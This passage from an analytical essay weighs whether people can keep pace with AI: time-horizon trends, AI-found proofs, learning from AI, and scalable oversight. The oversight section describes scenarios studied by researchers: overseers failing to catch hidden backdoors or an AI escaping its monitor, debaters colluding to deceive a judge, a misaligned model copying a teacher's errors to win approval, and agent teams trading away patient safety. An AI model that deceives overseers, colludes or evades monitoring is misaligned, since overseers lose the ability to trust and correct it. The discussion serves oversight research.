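One objection is that the quantities in the table aren't comparable. Doubling a soldier's rate of fire doubles the number of shots, but a time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long a person would need, so doubling it doesn't double anything that an army or a government cares about. Years of training don't measure capability. A graduate who has trained for ten years performs like a human expert, not like an AI model from ten years ago, and the level of human experts changes little from one decade to the next.

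Even within time horizons, gains of the same multiple are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in time horizons was thus easier to achieve than it looked.

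The objection rules out any claim that AI will be some number of thousands of times as powerful as a trained person, but it doesn't rule out comparing lengths of time. The follower's lag and the interval between new generations of a technology are both measured in years, so dividing the lag by the interval gives the number of generations that pass while the follower catches up. No new generation arrived while Ngāpuhi built up their stock of muskets. The British army replaced its standard rifle about every twelve years between 1853 and 1888, so a follower 25 years behind was two rifles behind. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. At that pace, nearly fifty would appear during a ten-year training. Many of the fifty might be minor, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much.

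METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but from very different starting points. A low starting point helps human learners less than it seems to. If AI in some field can now manage only tasks that take a person one minute, 17 doublings would bring it to about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A student who entered that field today would finish training at about the same time. This holds only if the trend continues in that field, which is the weakest step in the argument.

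METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, but real work often has neither. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam extrapolates METR's trend to a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, 2026, at an 80 percent success rate. OpenAI's own estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second.

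A gap of 133 times is about seven doublings. If real work improves as fast as the test tasks but from a lower level, it would lag by about two years at the latest rate, or four at the rate since 2019. That delay would help followers, but not enough for one that needs ten years to learn. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continued, it would change the conclusion about whether followers have time to learn, but so far the finding is based on a few months of data. Anthropic, which some critics think is well ahead of both companies, hasn't published comparable figures.

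### Why progress might slow

Much of AI's progress depends on more computing power, which can't grow at the present rate forever because factories have to make the chips and power stations have to run them. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which is slower than during a surge in 2023. If AI used half a percent of the world's electricity and that use also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need the entire supply in less than six years. More efficient chips would delay that limit by a few years.

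Efficiency is improving quickly, though. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of work the world's chips can do when running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better use of the same chips can sustain progress for a while after chip sales slow, but nobody knows for how long.

Data may run short as well. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because the model generates its own practice data. But part of the recent acceleration came from developers raising the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which had been very small. Once that share is large, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as developers' total computing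 power.

Reinforcement learning also does less for work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a METR test. Choosing a good research direction is even harder to train for because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right, and the same is true of choices in diplomacy and war.

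These limits are real, but none had visibly slowed the best models by November 2026. METR has seen no sign of time horizons leveling off, but it notes that a curve that later flattens looks just like an exponential early on, so no one can tell from the data where a ceiling might be.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The rate g could also rise, because AI now does some of the work of improving AI. In the lag model, doubling g squares the leader's advantage, so a lag that used to give the leader a 32-fold advantage would give it an advantage of about 1,000-fold.

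The best evidence of how fast a leading AI developer is improving its models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

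Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, but METR also thinks the company's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

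METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration and called that judgment very uncertain. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems with little human help.) Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI system in 2027 that would make human researchers unnecessary at an AI company, if nobody deliberately slows progress. Before METR's report, even the member of their group who expected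 the fastest progress gave only a 50 percent chance of such a system before 2029.

Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report* that such a system would not necessarily cause runaway growth. He describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, this labor adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. For growth to run away, each turn of the loop must be strong enough to drive a faster one. Davidson thinks recent evidence shows that better AI adds far more labor than he used to believe.

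Davidson is less sure about what the labor achieves. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips, so a company with a million AI researchers might leave most of them waiting. A twofold speedup without an obvious shortage of chips rules out the most pessimistic version of this view, but a shortage could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so progress would depend on ever larger training runs. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but that runaway growth is far from inevitable.

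The case for a speedup is now stronger than the case for an early slowdown, though much of it depends on one company's data. A follower planning for the next few years would be unwise to count on g falling by itself, although governments could decide to slow it.

### What would settle the question

Better data on real work would settle much of the dispute over g. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI succeeds at tasks inside their own companies. If they continue for another year or two and Anthropic joins them, outsiders could see whether success on messy work grows as fast as success on test tasks. If AI's horizon on real work doubled only every four years, human learners would be roughly where African buyers of rifles were in the 1880s, but if it doubled every few months, unaided learners would have no realistic chance of keeping up.

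The dispute over AI research requires a different test. A developer could give two research teams the same fixed supply of chips, let only one use the newest AI, and compare their progress. This would separate the effect of AI labor from that of more computing power. An evaluator such as METR would have to be free to publish the result.

Hardly anyone measures L for people and institutions. Each year, researchers could measure how long hospitals or ministries take after each major release to do with AI what the best users could do immediately. If that delay shrinks faster than AI's doubling time does, followers are catching up. If it stays at several years while AI doubles several times a year, followers are not catching up, even if they have improved a lot.

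## Whether people can learn what AI systems know

People who cannot learn from a fast-moving frontier fall behind, but quick learners may cope. How much people can learn from a more capable AI system depends on what they are trying to learn. Results, such as a proof or the best move in one chess position, are the easiest to learn. Many results rest on a concept, an idea that also helps with cases the learner has never seen. The ability to find new results and concepts unaided is the hardest to acquire.

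Countries that copied European armies could acquire all three. A gunner could read the right elevation off a printed table, a better student could learn why shells fall where they do, and Murata Tsuneyoshi could design a rifle of his own.

### Learning results

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns functions that turn several numbers into several others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Roughly, it held that if such a function never sends two neighboring points to the same place, it never does so with two distant points either. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find:

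F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

This function keeps neighboring points apart everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm that in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

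Finding the function was harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why the next day on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The condition on neighboring points requires 1,329 coefficients to vanish at once, but a typical polynomial of this size has only 120 adjustable coefficients. A brute-force search would therefore be very unlikely to find the function.

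Tao then worked out where the function comes from. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But if the two polynomials share no root, and a further condition fixes their scale, a small change to the pair always changes the product. Multiplication therefore gives nearby pairs different products but can give distant pairs the same one, which the conjecture ruled out. The remaining step is to cut the construction down to ordinary three-dimensional space, which works for only one of three types of cut. Tao admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which terms appear in the function but not the numbers in front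 of them.

Computer scientists had a similar experience with 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. A standard hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent, but Claude found one that did. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, and their version takes about n^1.9992 steps. They had tried similar approaches before without success. The main idea is easy to state. The algorithm uses a method for multiplying matrices from the 1980s but skips every step that contributes only to entries nobody needs.

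By October 14, nine days after the date of the first paper, Karingula and Lovett had a simpler argument, though with weaker exponents (*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, 2026). In their version, each wanted entry is the sum of six products that many entries share, minus one product of its own.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was much harder to read. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, a puzzle in which on–off switches must be set to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve such puzzles always grows exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work to understand its model's refutation, and Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had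 proposed ETH in 1999. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, according to Xu Yue (2026) in *China Science Daily*, so the team rewrote it more clearly before the release on October 26. OpenAI's researchers still planned a working group to write a proof that people could read in full.

In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted what they called an "elementary refutation" of ETH. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites their refutation.

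Researchers also began to build on the result. Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of theorems had assumed ETH to show that other problems are hard. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 could support much of the same kind of reasoning. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out that the refutation also disproves a related hypothesis, which neither OpenAI's paper nor Anthropic's had mentioned.

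None of this gave anyone a faster way to solve real puzzles. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The ideas in the proof are more useful than the algorithm to people trying to catch up.

### Why checking is easier than finding

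3-SAT illustrates the difference between finding a solution and checking one. A puzzle with 100 switches has about 10^30 possible settings, but someone who is given a setting only has to go through the rules once to see whether it works. Reading a proof is similar, because the reader follows one path and can ignore the others that the person or machine who found it had to explore.

Simplifying a proof is also easier than finding one. The simplifier already knows that a proof exists and what it shows, and can shorten it, replace a long argument with a known theorem, or settle for a weaker conclusion, as Karingula and Lovett did. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem had been solved by an AI system mentions that just knowing which way the problem would come out helped.

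That researcher nevertheless found the proof hard to read. It looked well written, but it gave little intuition and introduced a lot of notation, as if its author had kept going where most mathematicians would have stopped to look for something simpler. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen reports similar but milder trouble with an AI proof that extended a theorem of his from 2016. He presumed the proof was correct but expected to need some time to digest it.

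Such proofs may often have a clearer version. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof is easier to understand when it is short, not counting the length of familiar concepts. An AI system that doesn't define a useful new concept has to repeat the same steps, and a later reader can shorten the proof by supplying the definition. This isn't guaranteed to work. Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that some theorems have only enormously long proofs in one system of axioms but short proofs in a stronger one.

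The volume of AI mathematics may be a bigger obstacle than its difficulty. On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42 percent came with a complete certificate in the proof language Lean, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. If a specialist needed a month to digest each paper, all of them would take one person 31 years. The world has enough mathematicians to share that work, but each result took an average of only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding ten other results at roughly $2,000 in total. AI systems could easily produce mathematics faster than people can absorb it. When the ETH refutation arrived three weeks after the October papers,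 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he and his colleagues were still struggling with the earlier results.

The people who digested these proofs also had help from AI. Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to look for simplifications, and Tao discussed the Jacobian example with a chatbot and used it to confirm some calculations. These 2026 cases show that people can learn AI results quickly with AI help, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly people could have done so alone.

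Learners also have an unusual advantage in mathematics, because a Lean certificate settles whether a proof is valid. The reader only has to check that the formal statement means what it should, as Szeider did for ETH. According to OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 conversation between Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, both saw AI as especially helpful where verification is strong.

Few of the skills that decide who holds power can be checked this way. A government can carry out a war plan only once, and afterward nobody can easily tell whether the plan was good or just lucky. Students in these fields would have to trust much of what the AI taught them. A misaligned AI could teach them something false, and they might not find out for years.

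### Learning concepts

Some of the ideas in AI proofs come from people. Yuen was pleased to find that the AI proof started where his own paper ended. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favorite techniques in two of OpenAI's October solutions, though the problems seemed unrelated. A person who already knows half of a proof has a good chance of learning the rest. It is harder to say whether people can learn ideas that no person has ever had.

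*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025) used chess to test whether people can learn what an AI system knows. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity associated with particular plans. They kept only patterns that contained something missing from human games and that another program could learn to use. They then made puzzles from chess positions in which each pattern was strong, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

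Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of the world rankings. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
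| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, these percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. One concept involved making a small threat first to lure an enemy pawn forward. In one line of AlphaZero's analysis, this made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which chess teachers normally warn against. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

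The result is encouraging but small. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. No control group practiced without AlphaZero's explanations, so part of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final round. With another concept, one player found the right move before the lesson and missed a similar one afterward. Several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

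The players agreed with AlphaZero more often than before, but they still disagreed with it on more than half of the final puzzles. Schut and colleagues didn't measure whether the players became stronger at chess. Because the researchers discarded any concept that another program could not learn, the experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are too hard to teach.

Evidence from the game of Go covers far more people. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, four games to one. Within a few years, professionals could study with free programs that rated every possible move. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much worse each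 move was than the program's own choice.

Human Go play became clearly better after superhuman programs arrived. Professionals also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before. Other changes in training may have contributed, since nobody assigned players at random to study with a computer. But the timing fits well, and professionals had already been studying the game intensively for generations.

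The professionals caught up a little with one fixed program, but the best programs improved much more. In October 2017, DeepMind announced that a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, had won 100 games to none against the version that defeated Lee. In January 2018, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to the Chinese program Fine Art even with a two-stone head start.

A later episode suggests that studying an AI system's weaknesses is a more useful way to learn from it. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They found that KataGo often failed to defend a large group of its stones when an opponent slowly surrounded it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, studied the trick and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a top program without any computer help during play. Learning this one weakness let him win without becoming better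 at Go than the program. Developers can train a program to defend against a known trick, though later research found that new attacks still worked on the improved versions.

### Learning the ability itself

AI could also teach people directly, as a human tutor does. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 194 students in a Harvard physics course. In one week, half of the students learned a topic at home from an AI tutor while the others attended a well-designed class, and the next week the groups swapped. Judging by tests after each lesson, the typical student learned about twice as much from the tutor, usually in less time. The researchers had instructed the tutor to give one step at a time and had supplied it with correct solutions. The trial did not measure how much students remembered months later.

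Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer, and a control group had only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the tutoring version raised them by 127 percent. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the control group. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group, and they generally did not realize that they had learned less.

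Like the Turkish students, adults can learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those without it, and were not significantly faster at the task. Users who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who mostly had it write the code.

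Experts who use AI may lose skills they already have. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of those they examined without it in the three months after. The study was not randomized, and a change in the mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. Still, it is worrying that doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies could lose so much skill within a few months.

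Deskilling could harm research. Young mathematicians learn to do research by solving open problems of modest difficulty, which AI now solves in bulk. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) expect graduate students to suffer most from the upheaval. If fewer students become mathematicians, fewer people will be able to understand future proofs.

### The teacher who leaves

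The exam in Turkey tested what learners could do without their teacher. Colonial schooling often left people able to work on their own, using knowledge that nobody could take back. Surendranath Banerjea kept his education when the government dismissed him, and Japan kept its engineering skills after its foreign engineers went home.

Learning with AI can work in the same way, as it apparently did at Harvard, and good teaching is much more widely available than it was under the empires. But the pressure to learn is weaker. Colonial pupils had to become competent because their teachers could not keep doing their work for them all their lives, whereas a student with a chatbot can put off becoming competent indefinitely.

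Human ability also limits how far teaching can help people catch up with AI. Colonial teachers were human, so a gifted pupil could equal or surpass them. Good AI tutors might bring many more people up to the level of today's experts, and a society with more experts could check more of what AI produces. But none of these trials tested whether a tutor could take a person beyond the best human performance, which AI has already surpassed in parts of mathematics. The Harvard tutor taught physics that experts have long understood. The AlphaZero experiment came closest to such a test, but it used only a few dozen puzzles. Even a student who learned everything that could be taught could not think as fast as an AI system or be copied as it can, because those advantages come from its hardware.

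### Raising human ability

Some people conclude that humans should change their own brains. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 partly for this reason. He argues that people communicate with computers far too slowly, and that a fast connection between brain and machine would let people merge with AI and so keep up with it. Neuralink placed its first implant in a patient in January 2024. The patient, who was paralyzed below the shoulders, learned to move a cursor and play computer games by thought.

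This is a great benefit for someone who cannot use their hands, but it restores an ability that most people already have. A faster connection may not help much with thinking either. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2024) estimates that people process only about ten bits of information per second when they type, play games or solve puzzles, even though their senses take in far more. If that is right, the bottleneck is in the brain. Someone whose implant gave them instant access to an AI model would be more closely connected to it, but would find it just as hard to know when the AI was wrong.

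Others want to raise intelligence through genetics. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that, with an ideal genetic test, picking the best of ten embryos from fertility treatment would add about 11.5 IQ points on average, and picking the best of a hundred would add about 19. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the far less accurate tests then available would add about 2.5 points. More recent proposals would edit many genes at once. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Berkeley Genomics Project has argued that a generation of much more intelligent people could help humanity deal with AI.

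The main difficulty with genetic selection is how long it takes. Genes influence intelligence largely by shaping how a brain grows, so selecting embryos does nothing for anyone already alive. A child conceived in early 2027 would be an adult in 2045 and might finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. Even if governments agreed to Kokotajlo's plan to hold back superintelligence until 2040, that child would be about thirteen when the delay ended. Editing the genes of adult brains would avoid the wait, but nobody has shown that it could make an adult more intelligent. Genetic selection therefore makes sense as a response to AI only if people first slow AI down by decades.

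### Experiments that could decide it

A better version of the AlphaZero study would largely settle whether people can learn AI concepts. Researchers could randomly assign at least fifty strong players to study either AlphaZero's concepts or ordinary advanced puzzles for the same number of hours. Six months later, both groups would play without help against a fixed version of a chess program. If the first group did clearly better, that would show that people can learn some of what makes AlphaZero strong.

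Mathematicians could run a similar test on themselves. One group would spend a month studying a set of AI proofs while another studied recent human work in the same field, and then both would attempt new problems without AI. If the first group did better on closely related problems, that would show they had learned concepts from the proofs. If they also did better on unrelated problems, they would have gained some of the ability used to produce the proofs, a result no study has yet found.

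It would be easier for specialists to count, after a year, how many of the 372 October papers someone can explain at a blackboard, and compare that with the number of new AI results in the same period. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all of these papers could use the ideas to do new things. If the number of unexplained results keeps growing, most of those ideas will be useful only to AI systems.

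Testing whether people can learn from AI takes longer in fields where answers can't be checked quickly. An AI system could train a group of political forecasters for several months, and researchers could then compare their unaided predictions with a control group's over the next two or three years. If the trained forecasters did no better, people would have little reason to expect to learn diplomacy or strategy from AI in time to use what they learned.

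## Whether trusted AI can oversee more capable AI

People who cannot learn enough to check an advanced AI system could have AI they trust check it for them, an approach called scalable oversight. If that fails, they will make decisions based on advice they cannot assess, from systems whose aims they do not know.

### A chain of overseers

The most ambitious proposal extends trust one step at a time. People begin with a modest AI system, A, which they test and study until they are confident in it. A then helps them judge a somewhat more capable system, B, by pointing out errors, dangerous actions and signs of deception in B's work. If B passes, it helps them judge a still more capable system, C, and so on up to the most capable system they want to use. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight.

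This approach is attractive because no overseer has to judge a system much more capable than itself. But to take over as overseer, B has to behave well and also be good at finding faults in other systems, which is a different skill from writing software or proving theorems. It also has to report those faults honestly and in terms that people can follow, or people will be approving systems without knowing why.

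If each step succeeds with probability p once the earlier steps have succeeded, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95 percent per step, a ten-step chain succeeds about 60 percent of the time. For that chain to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99 percent of the time.

One wrong approval can also make later approvals unreliable, because each approved system judges the next. If a misaligned B is wrongly approved, it could approve a misaligned C, which would then judge the system after it.

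Developers would have to extend the chain of oversight whenever they built a stronger model, and each extension could fail. Engels and colleagues express this repeated risk as a half-life. If each extension fails with probability q, extensions are a time τ apart, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after τ × ln(1/2)/ln(1 − q). With a 10 percent risk per extension and an extension every six months, the half-life is about 3.3 years.

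### Weak teachers and strong students

Early experiments tested the more basic question of whether a weak supervisor can improve a stronger system at all. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used small models as stand-ins for people. They trained a small model to do a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model usually became more accurate than its teacher. With their best method, GPT-4 taught by a GPT-2-level model performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to what overseers need to teach.

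In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 12 pairs of smaller models on 15 language tasks. The students averaged 75.1 percent accuracy at first, and the teachers, which had already trained on the task, averaged 79.2 percent. After learning from the teachers' labels, the students averaged 82.5 percent. Training on correct answers would have brought them to 86.3 percent, so the imperfect labels gave them a little under half of the possible improvement over their teachers.

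A student model can outperform its teacher because training draws out knowledge the student already has. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but that a student trained on correct answers got right. Students trained on the teacher's labels still answered 71.9 percent of these correctly, which they could not have learned from those labels. Students also gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own.

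Too much training on the labels can undo the benefit, because the student starts to copy the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the method's main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. Neither experiment included a student with a reason to hide what it knew. A misaligned system might recognize the teacher's mistakes and repeat them because doing so earned approval.

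### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. A judge who could not find the flaw in a clever argument might still recognize it once the opposing system pointed it out.

Several experiments have supported the idea. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a long story that the judges could not read in full. The judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. A year later Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and AI judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent.

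In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might argue for either side. It did not always work better than letting the judge answer alone, but it clearly did when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

That pattern weakens the case for using debate on advanced AI. In the reading tests, the debaters knew more only because the researchers had hidden the story from the judge, and a debater could settle a point by quoting it. A far more capable system would know more because it could follow longer or harder reasoning, and it might have no short quotation that settles the point. Engels and colleagues add that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other.

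### Measuring oversight across a gap

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games to find out how fast oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. Each game had an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge hears two debaters and picks an answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates.

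They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50 percent chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives the stronger side about a 91 percent chance. Each model got separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn.

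The same formula gives the number of steps a chain should have. Suppose people want to oversee a system 400 points more capable than the one they trust. Suppose also that both sides gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, and that the overseer leads by 400 points when the two are equally capable.

| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
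|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Smaller steps are safer, but each added step is another chance to fail, so two steps work best here. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is generally best when the system being overseen has the advantage at equal ability, so a chain of overseers cannot make up for that advantage.

With the ratings from the actual games, a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

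| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but this means little because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further for larger gaps. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US aircraft safety standard of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours.

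These figures are not forecasts for real AI systems. Engels and colleagues tested only single-step games and calculated the results of longer chains from them. The models dated from early 2025, and the opponents misbehaved because they were instructed to. A 400-point gap is also large, since people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. But the study shows that the result depends heavily on the task. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped overseers but hardly helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code, it helped the opponents more, although they gained by producing more working backdoors, not by hiding them better.

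### Overseers with the same blind spots

One remedy for a weak overseer is to use several. If three overseers each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one dangerous action in a thousand. If they share the same blind spot, all three could miss as many as one in ten.

Goel and colleagues measured how far models share mistakes. Their measure starts from an older formula,

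κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance. If they did so on 91 percent, κ would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

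They then had nine models grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On a version of the test with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

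In a further comparison of 130 models, the more capable models' mistakes were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. The study can't establish the cause, and it used multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, buying an overseer from a rival company gives less protection than it seems to.

A team of AI systems can also fail even when each behaves well alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. Each model therefore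 had to decide how much safety to give up.

A single agent usually gave up less safety than a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model). With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The two smallest gaps among the models were 5 points or less. On another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A developer therefore can't predict how safe a team will be from the model's capability or from how it behaves when working alone.

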